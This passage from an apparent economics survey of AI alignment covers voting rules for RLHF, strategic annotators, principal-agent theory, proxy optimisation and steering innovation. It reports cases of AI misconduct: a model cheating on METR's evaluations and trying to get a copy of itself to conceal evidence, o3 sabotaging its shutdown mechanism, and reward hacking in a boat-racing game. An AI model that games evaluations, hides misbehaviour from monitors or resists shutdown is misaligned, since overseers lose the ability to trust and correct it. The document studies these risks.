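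Taking majority votes first doesn't solve the problem, since any such linear rule that uses only majority results can overrule a unanimous preference. Ge and colleagues propose a rule that keeps every unanimous preference and, subject to that, favours answers that win many majority contests. According to Halpern and colleagues, Hollender and Kraiczy extend the failure to more flexible reward models in *Enforcing Axioms for AI Alignment under Loss-Based Rules* (2026). The proof by Ge and colleagues constructs a case where training goes wrong, so it doesn't show how often this happens in practice.

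### How much welfare training can lose

In *Distortion of AI Alignment*, Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025) ask how bad the result can get. They define distortion as the worst-case ratio of the highest average utility a model could achieve to the average utility the training method achieves. In the first example, choosing A gives a ratio of 940/600, or about 1.6.

They put utilities on a scale from 0 to 1 and assume that everyone chooses by the Bradley–Terry formula, with a number β for how consistent people are. In the first example, where a difference of a tenth of the scale led people to pick their favourite 73 percent of the time, β is 10. If each person makes one comparison and there are many possible answers, no method can guarantee a distortion below

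$$\frac{\beta}{2}\cdot\frac{1+e^{-\beta}}{1-e^{-\beta}}$$

which is about 5 at β = 10.

Suppose 32 people value one special answer at 10 and all others at 0, while 68 people value the special answer at 0 and all others at 1. The special answer is worth 320 points in total, and each of the others is worth 68. But every answer gets about half the votes against any rival, so a developer relying on these comparisons could find the special answer only by luck.

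Nash learning achieves the best possible guarantee, and keeps it when training limits how far the model can drift from the original. It trains a model to give a mix of answers that no other mix would beat on average. If majorities prefer A to B, B to C and C to A, it gives each answer some of the time. For RLHF without the penalty for drifting, the worst case at β = 10 is above 5 but at most 25. With a limit on drifting, RLHF's worst case can grow exponentially with β, because the best answer may be one that the original model almost never gives. Training then selects among the remaining answers, whose scores may be badly wrong.

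But a guarantee of one-fifth of the possible welfare is weak, and it gets weaker as people become more consistent. If nobody in the first example made mistakes, Nash learning would also choose A.

How often majorities form cycles in practice also matters. *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning* (2026) cites a result that cycles become almost certain as the number of annotators grows, but this can't be true of every population. If everyone holds one of two rankings, the larger group's ranking wins every vote, so no cycle forms however many people take part.

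*Aligning Large Language Models with Human Feedback* (2026) reports an experiment in which a language model trained by Nash learning won 59.8 percent of comparisons with an RLHF version on summarising texts. Nash learning trains a model to win such comparisons, so the result shows that the method works as intended, but not that it makes people better off. Nash learning is also harder to carry out than RLHF.

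### What people gain by exaggerating

The discussion so far has assumed that everyone answers honestly. Conitzer and colleagues imagine three people rating an answer from 0 to 10. One thinks it deserves a 3 and expects the other two to give it a 6. If the developer averages the ratings, her honest 3 gives a result of 5, but a dishonest 0 gives 4, which is closer to what she wants. If the developer takes the median, the result is 6 either way, so she gains nothing by lying.

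The median works because the three are choosing a point on a single scale. In general, when there are three or more possible answers, the Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem shows that every reasonable voting rule sometimes rewards a dishonest vote. *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues, 2025) applies this to training and shows that a single strategic annotator can make the result of an existing method almost arbitrarily bad by claiming to care strongly about a feature that matters to nobody. But a method that never rewards lying may achieve only 1/*k* of the best possible welfare with *k* annotators, or a tenth with ten.

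One proposal is to estimate each annotator's weights separately and take the median weight for each feature, with some caution where data are scarce. Annotators then gain almost nothing by lying about their preferences, and the outcome approaches the best result as the number of annotators and the amount of data grow. The method requires the model to be able to vary each feature of its answers independently, which is doubtful for features such as length and detail.

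Mechanism design, the branch of economics that designs rules for people who may lie, also uses payments to discourage lying. *Mechanism Design for LLM Fine-tuning with Multiple Reward Models* (2024) finds that without payments, groups usually gain by misreporting their preferences to a system that maximises total welfare. The standard scheme charges each group for the loss its report causes others. If the points in the first example are dollars, the group of 40 gets B and pays 60 dollars. The group of 60 could get A by pretending it was worth 500 dollars more to them, but they would then pay 400 dollars for a gain of 60. Such payments are awkward when the company has hired the annotators.

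A developer could also pick one person at random and follow her wishes. Nobody then gains by lying, because a person's report counts only if she is chosen. *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* uses this rule as its main example of a system safe from manipulation. In the example with the 60 and the 40, the rule gives an expected welfare of 736, compared with 600 from an honest majority vote.

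One annotator among thousands has little to gain from lying and may not know how the company uses her answers. An organised group that floods a chatbot with feedback is a more serious worry.

### Whether the answers measure welfare

All of these methods assume that people's answers reflect preferences. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, argue that they often don't. Survey researchers have known since the 1960s that many people, when asked the same political questions months apart, answer almost at random. People also choose differently when a treatment is described as having a "90 percent survival rate" rather than a "10 percent mortality rate". And two annotators may disagree about which answer is more helpful because one takes "helpful" to mean informative and the other comforting.

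When Ghafouri and colleagues removed the most inconsistent annotators from training data, the majority verdict on whether something was harmful flipped for 18.6 percent of prompts. Part of this large effect could come from losing people who hold different views. Inconsistency also revealed the majority's weak preference in the first example. A developer who sees an annotator change her answer can't easily tell whether she has a weak preference, has no opinion or misread the question.

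Even a firm preference may be a poor guide to welfare. A patient may choose the more confident medical advice without knowing that it is wrong. People also adapt to hardship, and an AI system can change what they want, as with the girl who hoped to become a surgeon. *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment* (2026) criticises current methods for treating preferences as fixed. When an AI system changes preferences, repeated training can reinforce the change. Suppose 45 percent of users prefer flattering answers, and a year with a mildly flattering chatbot raises that to 55 percent. The next round of comparisons will favour flattery, and the company can say that it is giving people what they want.

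The people who compare answers may also differ from those who live with the consequences. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) notes that comparisons from an unrepresentative group of contractors don't measure society's preferences. If the 60 made up 80 percent of the annotators, A would get about 58 votes out of 100 even with the helpful inconsistency. A representative sample of users would still leave out third parties, such as people who receive an email that a chatbot wrote for a scammer.

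Whose preferences a company should collect depends on why it is collecting them. *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (2026) distinguishes annotators who extend the designers' own judgement, those who provide evidence about some fact, and those who have the authority to decide on the public's behalf. A company could reasonably dismiss an annotator of the first kind for ignoring its guidelines, and could give a doctor's answers more weight when it wants evidence on a medical question. Neither would be acceptable if the annotators are there to represent the public.

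### The case for explicit voting rules, and its critics

Conitzer and colleagues argue that developers should choose deliberately how to combine preferences, drawing on social choice theory, the study of collective decisions. They expect this to produce a fairer system, more accurate answers to factual questions and wider public acceptance. In one proposal, a jury ranks the answers to each prompt and an explicit voting rule combines the rankings before training. In another, the developer trains a model to predict how different kinds of people would rate an answer, then adds up the predicted ratings across a representative population. The second proposal could correct for an unrepresentative pool of annotators, but only if the predictions are accurate for groups that supplied little data.

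Ghafouri and colleagues don't reject such methods, but they want developers to check first that people's answers express actual preferences. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* goes further, objecting to the use of preferences as the foundation of alignment. People's preferences change, and some people want to hurt others. A better voting rule would not help with spiteful preferences, since it would only count them more accurately. Conitzer and colleagues themselves ask whether correcting people's answers might remove valuable information or give someone an excuse to discard inconvenient views.

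The critics have the stronger case on questions where people have no settled opinion or don't know the facts. But a developer who sets preferences aside still has to choose among conflicting views of what is good for people. If she chooses alone, that is the case described in the last row of the table.

Sometimes a developer can avoid combining preferences. *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) finds that building one fixed set of priorities into a model removes the option of choosing others later. If the chatbot gave A to the 60 and B to the 40, total welfare would be 1,000, more than if everyone got the same answer. Giving each user the answer she prefers works for a recipe or a reading list, but it brings back the externality when one person's answer affects somebody else, as the swindler's email does.

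## Incomplete instructions and the gaming of measured targets

Even if people agreed on a single objective, a developer would still have to express it in a form that an AI system can act on. Employers face a similar difficulty, which economists call the principal-agent problem. One person, the principal, relies on another, the agent, to act for her. In his Nobel lecture, *Pay for Performance and Beyond*, Holmström (2016) says trouble arises because the agent's preferences differ from the principal's and because the principal can't measure the agent's performance perfectly.

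A contract that covered every action in every circumstance would solve the problem if a court could enforce it, but nobody can write one. Even a simple promise to deliver 100 pounds of peas next Tuesday for 200 dollars leaves open what happens if a hurricane destroys the crop or the peas arrive rotten. Contracts have gaps because people can't foresee everything, drafting takes time, and courts can't verify some of what matters. Sometimes people leave gaps on purpose because they expect to know more later.

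Trade continues because law, custom and trust fill the gaps in contracts. A court will assume that a buyer who ordered peas meant edible ones, and a farmer who wants the same customer next year will replace a rotten delivery without a lawsuit.

### A reward function as a contract

In *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment*, Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield (2018) argue that a reward function, the rule that scores an AI system's behaviour in training, is an incomplete contract too. Designers can't imagine every situation and don't know how to express some goals in a form a machine can learn. A system that OpenAI rewarded for points in a boat-racing game learned to circle around the targets that gave points and never finished the race. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield conclude that designers should treat such gaps as routine and plan for them.

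Their example is a robot that learns to carry boxes across an empty room. If someone later puts a vase in its path, the robot knocks it over, because its reward depends only on boxes. A person whose contract mentions only boxes would still walk around the vase, because she might otherwise have to pay for it, lose her job or feel ashamed. The robot has none of these reasons unless someone builds them in.

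A penalty for broken vases would not be enough. If the boxes hold equipment that trauma patients urgently need, the robot should probably ignore the vase, unless the patients consider it sacred. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield therefore want AI systems to predict what a community would judge wrong in each context and weigh that judgement in their decisions.

Language models have since learned a great deal about human norms from text, and most could explain why the vase matters. It is less certain that this knowledge controls what they do. The analogy with contracts also doesn't show which reward a designer should write, and *Reward Shaping for (Inference-Time) Alignment* (2026) describes Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield's work as mostly a conceptual framework. Economists do have a more exact result for one common kind of gap.

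### Why weaker incentives can work better

Suppose a worker divides 10 units of effort between speed, which her employer can measure, and reliability, which he can't. The value of her work is the sum of the square roots of the two amounts. An even split gives √5 + √5, or 4.47. If the employer rewards only speed and she puts all her effort into it, the value is √10, or 3.16. She would need to put 20 units of effort into speed to match the value of the even split.

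Holmström and Milgrom (1991), in *Multitask Principal–Agent Analyses*, showed that the best reward for a measured task depends on how that reward affects unmeasured tasks. If a school pays teachers by test scores, for example, they may spend less time on creative problem-solving. The model can explain why employers pay fixed wages even when they have good measures of output.

A bonus can still be useful because people work harder for it. Suppose the worker takes pride in her work and, on a fixed wage, puts in 6 units of effort, evenly split. A moderate bonus raises her total effort but doubles the weight she gives to speed, and a very large one makes her forget reliability:

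| Bonus for speed | Effort on speed | Effort on reliability | Value |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3 | 3 | 3.46 |
| Moderate | 8 | 2 | 4.24 |
| Very large | 12 | 0 | 3.46 |

With the very large bonus she works twice as hard as on a fixed wage, and the employer is no better off.

Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield apply this to self-driving cars. A designer can easily reward a car for arriving quickly, but rewarding it for helping traffic flow by accommodating other drivers is hard. She may therefore need to reward speed less strongly than she could.

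If the system learns from only one reward, however, halving that reward changes nothing, because the same behaviour still scores highest. A weaker incentive helps only if something else favours the unmeasured task, as the worker's pride does. For a language model, that could be the habits it learned from human text. Developers partly preserve these habits when they penalise the model for departing too far from its earlier behaviour.

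*Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation* (2026) also applies the multitask result to AI and finds that the structure of the performance measure is unusually transparent there. Developers can study exactly what their score rewards, though they still can't list what they never thought to measure.

### When optimising a proxy makes people worse off

In the example with 10 units of effort, the employer loses less than a third of the value when reliability is neglected. *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) examines when the loss has no limit. In its model, people care about several attributes of the world, and the system pursues a proxy, an objective that includes only some of them.

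They illustrate the model with a content recommendation system. Its designers care about advertising revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community wellbeing. Total value is the sum of the four, and because attention is limited, their squares can add up to at most 100. Revenue is easy to measure, engagement and diversity are harder, and community wellbeing is extremely hard. The designers include only revenue and engagement in the proxy.

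Suppose revenue and engagement start at 1 each, and diversity and wellbeing at 7 each, for a total of 16. As the system shifts attention towards revenue and engagement, the total rises to 20, when all four are at 5. It then falls to 14.1, when revenue and engagement reach about 7.1 and the other two reach zero. The proxy rises throughout, so designers who watch only the proxy don't see the total fall.

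Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that the loss can grow without limit under these conditions:

- People value every attribute, but limited resources mean that no attribute can keep rising unless another falls.
- Moving the world far enough in any direction leads to a state that is either impossible or very bad.
- At least one omitted attribute can get bad enough.
- The system keeps optimising the same proxy as far as it can.

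Welfare will then end up at or below any given level, however low, provided that the omitted attribute can fall far enough. This holds whichever attributes the designers include, as long as they leave out at least one.

The second condition rules out cases where the trade-off never gets worse. If the value of the worker's effort were speed plus reliability, it would be 10 however she divided her time. If the value were the sum of their logarithms, it would fall without limit as her effort on reliability approached zero.

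The theorem describes the result of unlimited optimisation, but it doesn't show how soon the harm begins, and developers stop training long before reaching that limit. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026) notes that the known cases of systems exploiting flaws in their rewards are typically benign. For example, the boat that circled its targets harmed nobody. The theorem gives a reason to expect worse outcomes from more capable systems with equally incomplete objectives.

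One remedy is to make the system leave every unmentioned attribute unchanged. In the recommendation example, this prevents the fall to 14.1, but the total stays at 16 because there is no spare attention to use. It is also hard to protect a large set of attributes that nobody has listed.

Another remedy is to keep updating the proxy so that it contains the attributes that matter most at the time. The designers could start with revenue and engagement and stop the system when the total reaches 20. This works if the system doesn't waste resources and changes the world slowly enough for people to react. Combining the two remedies guarantees that the system eventually reaches the best possible state. But the designers must know how much every attribute matters at each step, including community wellbeing, which they can hardly measure.

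### Cheating on a test of ability

An AI system can also distort the measurements people use to judge it. In June, METR (2026), an organisation that tests AI models, evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on software tasks to estimate its time horizon. A model's time horizon is the length of task, in hours of skilled human work, that it completes half the time. METR detected more cheating by GPT-5.6 Sol than by any other public model it had tested with the same set-up. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that detailed the expected answer.

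The estimate depends almost entirely on how METR treats these attempts:

| Treatment of cheating | Estimated time horizon |
|---|---|
| Count it as failure, METR's standard method | 11.3 hours |
| Leave those attempts out | 71 hours |
| Count it as success | Over 270 hours |

METR considers none of these figures robust. Even the lowest has a 95 percent confidence interval of 5 to 40 hours. METR relied on other benchmark scores and the long-term trend to conclude that the model was not far ahead of its rivals. METR needed OpenAI's approval to publish, but says this did not change its conclusions.

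OpenAI also told METR about incidents inside the company, including attempts by the model to get another copy of itself to conceal evidence of misbehaviour. METR found it reassuring that OpenAI had caught and reported these incidents. It would worry more if future models showed much less visible misbehaviour, since they might have learned to evade detection. If a company trains its models until its monitors stop raising alarms, the number of alarms becomes another measured target.

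### The cost of checking

In *Some Simple Economics of AGI*, Catalini, Hui and Wu argue that the time people have for checking AI's work will limit its value. They compare the cost of having AI do a task with the cost of verifying the result:

| | People can afford to check | People can't afford to check |
|---|---|---|
| **AI does it cheaply** | Safe industrial zone | Runaway risk zone |
| **AI can't do it cheaply** | Human artisan zone | Pure tacit zone |

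They write the cost of checking as

$$c_H = \frac{w\,t}{S}$$

where *w* is the expert's wage, *t* is how long mistakes take to show up and *S* is her experience. Suppose the wage is 100 dollars an hour, mistakes take three hours to appear and *S* is 2. Checking costs 150 dollars, which a company with a budget of 200 will pay. If *S* falls to 1, the cost rises to 300 dollars, and the company may use the AI's work unchecked. Liability for harm would give it a reason to raise the budget.

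Catalini, Hui and Wu define the "measurability gap" as the share of tasks AI can do cheaply minus the share people can afford to check. If these shares are 80 and 50 percent, the gap is 30 points. But AI may not yet be able to do some of the tasks people can check. If only 40 percent of all tasks are ones that AI can do cheaply and people can afford to check, AI can cheaply do another 40 percent that nobody can afford to check, so the gap understates the danger.

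They expect the gap to widen because computing power keeps making AI cheaper, while experts become scarcer as AI does the routine work on which juniors used to learn. In their model, if AI does half of that work and juniors get no other practice in its place, experience eventually halves and the cost of checking doubles. When experts correct an AI system, they also produce training data that helps it take over more of their work.

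The forecast is least convincing where checking takes little human time. A computer can check a formal mathematical proof, no matter how long it took to find. Catalini, Hui and Wu also accept that simulated practice could train new experts and that better monitoring tools could reveal mistakes sooner. The gap is likely to be widest for work such as business strategy, where mistakes take years to appear.

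They treat alignment as something people must maintain. With *T* for the human time spent on oversight, Δ for a positive measurability gap and η for how quickly unchecked systems drift from what people intend, alignment settles at

$$\tau^*=\frac{T}{T+\eta\Delta}$$

on a scale from 0 to 1. If η is 1 and the gap is 0.3, spending a tenth of human time on oversight keeps alignment at 0.25, and spending half keeps it at 0.63. The drift is an assumption, and a model that nobody retrains doesn't change by itself. The equation fits a series of new models better, since each may find new ways to satisfy a measure without doing what people want.

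### Whether AI's consumption counts as welfare

In the same model, AI agents use up resources on work that passes automated tests but fails to do what people wanted. Catalini, Hui and Wu write the amount as

$$X=(1-\tau)(1-s)L$$

where *L* is the amount of AI labour and *s* is the share that people can verify. With 100 units of labour, 60 percent of it verified and alignment at 0.75, the loss is 10 units, which people can neither consume nor invest.

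Social welfare in their model is the discounted sum of

$$U(C)+\lambda V(X)$$

where *U*(*C*) is the utility of human consumption and *V*(*X*) is the utility of what the AI uses up. If λ is 0, AI is only a tool and the 10 units are pure waste. If λ is 1, AI systems are humanity's successors and their consumption counts in full. Human consumption could then fall to almost nothing without lowering total welfare, provided that the AI systems gained enough. The choice of λ is an ethical one, like the choice of whose utility enters a social welfare function.

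Applying λ to *X* is odd, however, because *X* measures failed work, such as software with a hidden security flaw, and producing more of it wouldn't make an AI system better off. A perfectly aligned system might have experiences that matter morally, but *X* would be zero, so the formula would not count its welfare. An economist who wanted to count AI welfare would need a separate measure of how well things go for the systems themselves, and would have to show that they have any welfare at all.

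### Where the comparison with employees breaks down

Wages, the threat of dismissal and reputation discipline human agents. An AI developer instead changes the model itself, so that behaviour she rewards becomes more likely. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield point out that because the designer sets the AI's goal, she and the AI need not, in principle, be in conflict. Conflict arises when the goal she sets differs from what she wants.

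An employer can sometimes avoid the conflict by selling the project to the agent. A taxi driver who rents a cab for a fixed sum and keeps the fares has reason to look after his customers. The equivalent for AI is to give the system the complete human utility function, which nobody knows how to write. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield suggest a partial version, in which a company could reward a photo-tagging system for the size of its social network and for avoiding bad publicity, as well as for accurate tags.

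Developers can threaten to shut a model down or retrain it, but the threat works only if the model has goals that a shutdown would frustrate, and such goals also give it a reason to resist. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* cites a 2025 test in which OpenAI's o3 model sabotaged its shutdown mechanism in 79 of 100 runs. When the researchers told the model to allow the shutdown, it still sabotaged the mechanism in 7 runs. They attributed this mainly to training that rewards finishing tasks, not to a wish to survive.

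A bad reputation makes it hard for a worker to find a job, whereas a model's bad reputation mostly hurts its developer, who loses customers. Reputation can be more informative for AI than for workers, because a flaw in one copy of a model is evidence about all the others. But customers learn less from it if the developer replaces the model every few months.

All these forms of discipline weaken when the agent is more capable than the principal. Suppose an agent gains 10 by cheating and loses 100 if the principal catches him. He stays honest as long as the chance of detection is above 10 percent. If he becomes skilled enough to lower it to 5 percent, the penalty must rise above 200 to deter him, but an AI system may have nothing comparable to lose.

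People already rely on agents who know more than they do. A patient who can't judge a surgeon's work, for example, can ask another surgeon. If an AI system surpasses every human expert, the best second opinion may come from another AI. Suppose the first system makes a serious mistake in 10 percent of cases. If an independent checker misses a tenth of these mistakes, they go undetected in 1 percent of cases. A checker with similar training may share the first system's blind spots, and if it misses nine-tenths of the mistakes, the figure rises to 9 percent.

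The principal may then keep only the right to decide, which economists Philippe Aghion and Jean Tirole call formal authority, while the agent has real authority, meaning that it can carry out its own choice in practice. A board is in this position if it can veto an AI's plan but can't understand it.

Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield suggest that a system's willingness to ask for guidance could reveal how well aligned it is. An aligned system loses little from human correction, because people would mostly choose what it would have chosen. But a misaligned system could ask often about decisions on which it agrees with people and not about the rest. The principal would have to specify which decisions the system must ask about, and if it understands its work much better than she does, she may not know which ones matter.

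## Steering innovation towards socially valuable uses

However well people learn to instruct and check AI systems, much depends on which systems developers build. Markets can produce the wrong kind of innovation as well as too little of it. Suppose a company can develop either a drug for hair loss or one for a tropical disease. Ten million customers would pay 500 dollars each for the hair loss drug, while fifty million patients need the tropical disease drug but can pay only 20 dollars each. The company expects 5 billion dollars from the hair loss drug and 1 billion from the other, so it develops the hair loss drug. Its profits also leave out the wages that workers lose because of an invention and the danger the invention creates for bystanders.

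In *Distorted Innovation* (2023), Daron Acemoglu takes a middle position on the government's role in steering innovation. He assumes that competing companies and scientists are best at trying out new methods, but that the overall direction of their work can be systematically wrong. A government that accepts this would change which kinds of innovation are profitable and leave the inventing to companies and scientists.

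### When to give up some output for the worse off

Korinek and Stiglitz (2026), in *Steering Technological Progress*, ask when a planner should favour technologies that raise workers' incomes. In the basic model, from Korinek and Stiglitz's 2021 draft, people own different things, such as capital or a skill, and technology determines what each of them earns. Firms keep changing the technology until total income stops rising. A planner who can't move money between people stops when

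$$\sum_i \theta_i\,u_i'(c_i)\,\Delta y_i = 0$$

Here Δ*y* is the change in a person's income from the next small step, *u*′(*c*) is what an extra dollar is worth to her, and θ is her welfare weight. Firms in effect count every dollar equally, whoever receives it.

Suppose developers can pursue one of two innovations:

| | Workers' income | Owners' income | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Innovation A | −5 | +15 | +10 |
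| Innovation B | +4 | +2 | +6 |

The market favours A, but the planner prefers B if a dollar for workers counts more than 13/9 (about 1.44) times as much as a dollar for owners.

The standard objection goes back to Peter Diamond and James Mirrlees, who showed in 1971 that under certain conditions a government should keep production efficient however much it cares about equality. It should let firms maximise output, and redistribute afterwards. If transfers cost nothing, the government can choose A and move 10 from owners to workers. Each group then gains 5, which is better for both than B.

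But transfers usually lose some of the money. Under A, workers must receive 9 from the government to be as well off as under B. If a share *s* of the money arrives, owners pay 9/*s* and keep 15 − 9/*s*. This is less than the 2 they would get under B if *s* is below 9/13, that is, if more than about 31 percent of the money is lost.

Ordinary taxes may not lose that much. US budget guidance from 1992 assumed that each dollar of tax costs the economy an extra 25 cents. At that rate owners would pay 11.25 and keep 3.75, so A is still the better option. The bigger problem is that the payments may not continue. If workers see a 50% chance that a later government will cancel them, their expected loss from A is 0.5, compared with a certain gain of 4 from B.

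Diamond and Mirrlees had also allowed for taxes that discourage work. If a government can tax every good, and every kind of labour and capital, at its own rate, it can set workers' take-home pay separately from what firms pay them. It then gains nothing by making firms less productive. But actual income taxes treat a translator and an electrician with the same earnings alike, so a government that wants to help translators in particular has more reason to influence the technology.

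### Why a little steering can be cheap

Small departures from efficiency cost very little. In one version of Korinek and Stiglitz's model, either capital or labour performs each task. If the economy has equal amounts of both, firms automate half of the tasks. Their formula gives these results if a planner holds automation back:

| Share of tasks automated | Output | Workers' income | Owners' income |
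|---|---|---|---|
| 50% (the market's choice) | 100 | 50 | 50 |
| 40% | 98.0 | 58.8 | 39.2 |
| 30% | 92.1 | 64.5 | 27.6 |

Reducing automation from 50 to 40 percent costs owners 10.8 and brings workers 8.8, so workers gain about 81 cents for each dollar owners lose. A further reduction to 30 percent brings workers only 49 cents for each additional dollar owners lose. If a fifth of the money is lost when it is redistributed through taxes, a planner should therefore steer innovation only modestly away from automation and use taxes for the remaining redistribution.

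The efficiency objection fails altogether when firms choose a *less* productive technology to hold down wages. Suppose a specialised process produces 100 per worker, but the specialists can bargain for 60. A simplified process produces 90, and anyone will do the work for 35. The firm chooses the simplified process because it earns 55 per worker instead of 40. Steering the firm back to the specialised process would raise both output and wages. Korinek and Stiglitz suggest that conveyor belts and standard procedures in fast food may partly fit this description. They add that firms take too little account of whether a job is interesting or gives people a sense of purpose.

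Telling which innovations raise wages is harder than it looks, because making workers more productive can lower their pay. Suppose production uses equal amounts of machines and workers, with an elasticity of substitution of 0.5 between them. Doubling every worker's productivity raises output by a third but lowers wages by 11 percent, because labour becomes plentiful compared with the machines it needs. Doubling the productivity of machines instead raises output by the same third and wages by 78 percent.

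Korinek and Stiglitz think something like the first case happened to drivers when ride-hailing apps arrived. Acemoglu, Autor and Johnson (2026), in *Building pro-worker artificial intelligence*, report that the number of US taxi drivers and chauffeurs rose by around 60 percent between 2000 and 2018, while their earnings fell relative to the average. Established drivers lost out, but many people gained a job that had been closed to them.

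### Protective technologies before dangerous ones

Bostrom proposed a similar approach to danger in 2002. He called it differential technological development, and argued that societies should speed up technologies that protect people and slow down those that endanger them. Profits are a poor guide here too, because a company that discovers how to control dangerous AI protects billions of people who will never pay it.

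Take the earlier example of a dangerous AI system due in 10 years and a control method due in 20, with a hazard of 1 percent a year in between. A government has enough money to bring some of this research forward by five years:

| What arrives five years sooner | Years of danger | Total risk |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 10 | 9.6% |
| Both technologies | 10 | 9.6% |
| Only the dangerous system | 15 | 14.0% |
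| Only the control method | 5 | 4.9% |

In this example, general support for AI research speeds up both technologies and leaves the risk unchanged, whereas the same speed-up for the control method alone halves it. Speeding up both would have some value if people also faced other dangers that AI could remove.

Much research, however, advances both safety and capabilities. Safety researchers helped develop RLHF, the training method based on human comparisons, which also helped turn language models into commercial products. Suppose a project brings the control method forward by three years and the dangerous system by two. The danger then lasts nine years instead of ten, and the total risk falls to 8.6 percent. If the project instead brings the dangerous system forward by four years, the danger lasts eleven years and the risk rises to 10.5 percent, even though the control method still arrives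 three years sooner.

A funder therefore has to estimate both the benefits and the harms of a project, and researchers who want the grant have little reason to dwell on the harms. Some projects are easier to judge than others. Monitoring sewage for new viruses helps stop pandemics and gives attackers almost no useful information, while experiments that make a virus more contagious could help both vaccine makers and attackers. In AI, better security against model theft is closer to sewage monitoring.

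### The case for pro-worker AI

Acemoglu and colleagues apply the idea of steering to jobs. They define pro-worker technologies as those that make human skills and expertise more valuable by expanding what workers can do. Only technologies that create new tasks unambiguously qualify. Automation does not, and tools that merely speed up existing work have an uncertain effect on wages. "Expertise-leveling" tools let people with less training do an expert's work, which helps them but exposes the expert to competition.

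They illustrate the differences with three imaginary tools for aircraft mechanics. One shows an untrained person which screw to turn, so airlines no longer need to pay for a mechanic's knowledge. Another helps trained mechanics diagnose rare faults but also lets beginners compete with their seniors. The third trains mechanics to maintain spacecraft, a growing field with almost no established workers to displace.

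Their historical evidence shows that new tasks can matter a great deal. In 2018, more than six in ten American workers had jobs in specialties that did not exist in 1940. New work helps explain why automation has not driven labour's share of income towards zero, and why that share even rose for much of the twentieth century. But between 1981 and 2016, labour's share fell from 74 to 46 percent of value added in US manufacturing and from 58 to 52 percent of national income. After 1980, much of the new work was in professional, technical and managerial jobs, which did little to help people without degrees who had lost factory or office work.

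There is much less evidence on AI itself. Schneider Electric, an electrical equipment company, has built an AI assistant that helps engineers and electricians find faults. Engineers who use it reportedly write maintenance reports in half the time. Acemoglu and colleagues expect it to raise demand for these workers, but they have no data on wages. Faster reports could also reduce the number of engineers the company needs.

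Gans, in *WTF is pro-Worker AI*, objects that the definition of pro-worker AI combines conflicting aims. Expertise is valuable partly because it is scarce, and a tool that expands many workers' abilities makes it less scarce. Universal schooling also made literacy less scarce, but it is not usually considered bad for workers. He also doubts that anyone can tell in advance whether an AI teaching aid will make trained teachers more valuable or let more people do their job.

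His point about schooling is persuasive. Suppose a tool raises the pay of 100 beginners by 5,000 dollars each and lowers that of 20 experts by 10,000 dollars each. Workers gain 300,000 dollars overall, and the gains go to those who are paid less. Korinek and Stiglitz's planner would welcome that tool, though it isn't unambiguously pro-worker. Their test of who gains and how much is more useful for judging social welfare than a test of whether expertise became more valuable.

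Gans also complains that the paper's policies have no clear link to a market failure. Acemoglu and colleagues do name some market failures: developers' and firms' incentives, a tendency to continue along established paths, and an ideology in the AI field that favours automation. The abstract of the NBER version is more cautious than the Brookings one, and says only that these failures "may lead to underinvestment" in pro-worker AI.

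### Taxes, grants, purchases and prizes

Taxes are the clearest example of a distortion that a government could remove. Suppose a worker can do a job for 100 dollars and a machine can do it for 110. If taxes add 25 percent to the cost of labour and 5 percent to the cost of machines, a firm pays 125 dollars for the worker and 115.50 for the machine. It automates the job even though the machine uses more resources. Equalising the two tax rates would stop this without requiring officials to predict anything about AI.

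Research grants and public purchases may push technology in different directions. *Demand-pull, technology-push, and the direction of technological change* (2021) finds that innovation driven by new technical knowledge favours some inputs over others and can save labour, while growth in demand tends to have the opposite bias. A government that funds AI research might therefore use its purchases to offset some of that research's effect on jobs. Health care and education are natural places to try this because the state already pays for much of both. Acemoglu and colleagues put these two sectors first among their nine policy directions.

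Prizes suit cases where the government knows what it wants but not who can produce it. In 2009, several governments and the Gates Foundation began a $1.5 billion scheme that topped up the price of pneumococcal vaccines for poor countries. Companies earned the extra money only if they delivered vaccines that worked and that those countries wanted. A prize for safe AI would be harder to design, because developers could train their models to pass the tests without making them safer.

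### Prediction, capture and foreign competition

Korinek and Stiglitz accept that the most fundamental innovations are the hardest to steer because their effects are the least predictable. For example, they present navigation systems as helpful to workers because these systems let people without local knowledge drive for a living, but the systems also helped make experienced taxi drivers replaceable. One remedy they suggest is for governments to commit now to policies that take effect once an innovation's impact is clear. Developers would then have to predict the impact themselves, and would lose money if they were wrong. For this to work, they would also have to believe that a later government would keep the commitment.

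Companies will try to qualify for any subsidy. If the government subsidises tools that "assist" workers, the developer of a tool that tells untrained people which screw to turn can apply too, because the tool keeps a person on the job for now. Officials could wait for wage data before paying, but small firms might not survive the wait. Broad changes, such as taxing labour and machines at the same rate, leave less room for lobbying than a list of approved products.

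*The Mirage of Pro-Worker AI via Public Policy*, published by AEI, a US think tank, argues that governments should instead help workers adapt through training, competition and safety nets. It predicts that AI will raise productivity and that wages will rise as a result. The example with machines and workers shows why higher productivity doesn't guarantee higher wages, though training and safety nets would help whether wages rise or fall.

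A single country may also have little influence over technology that others build. If it promotes innovation B while foreign firms develop A and sell it everywhere, its workers may lose the 5 anyway, and foreign owners will collect the 15. Korinek, Schindler and Stiglitz (2021) warn in *Technological Progress, Artificial Intelligence, and Inclusive Growth* that AI favours the countries at the technological frontier, and propose reforms to global governance as well as domestic policies.

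A country's efforts to steer innovation should work best where foreign competition is weak. A car factory that keeps its workers could lose customers to a more automated one abroad, but a hospital that keeps its nurses won't lose many patients that way. Protective technology, such as a way to control AI, faces a different problem. The country that develops it doesn't become less safe when others copy it, but each country would prefer that another paid for the research.

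### Steering wages or sharing capital

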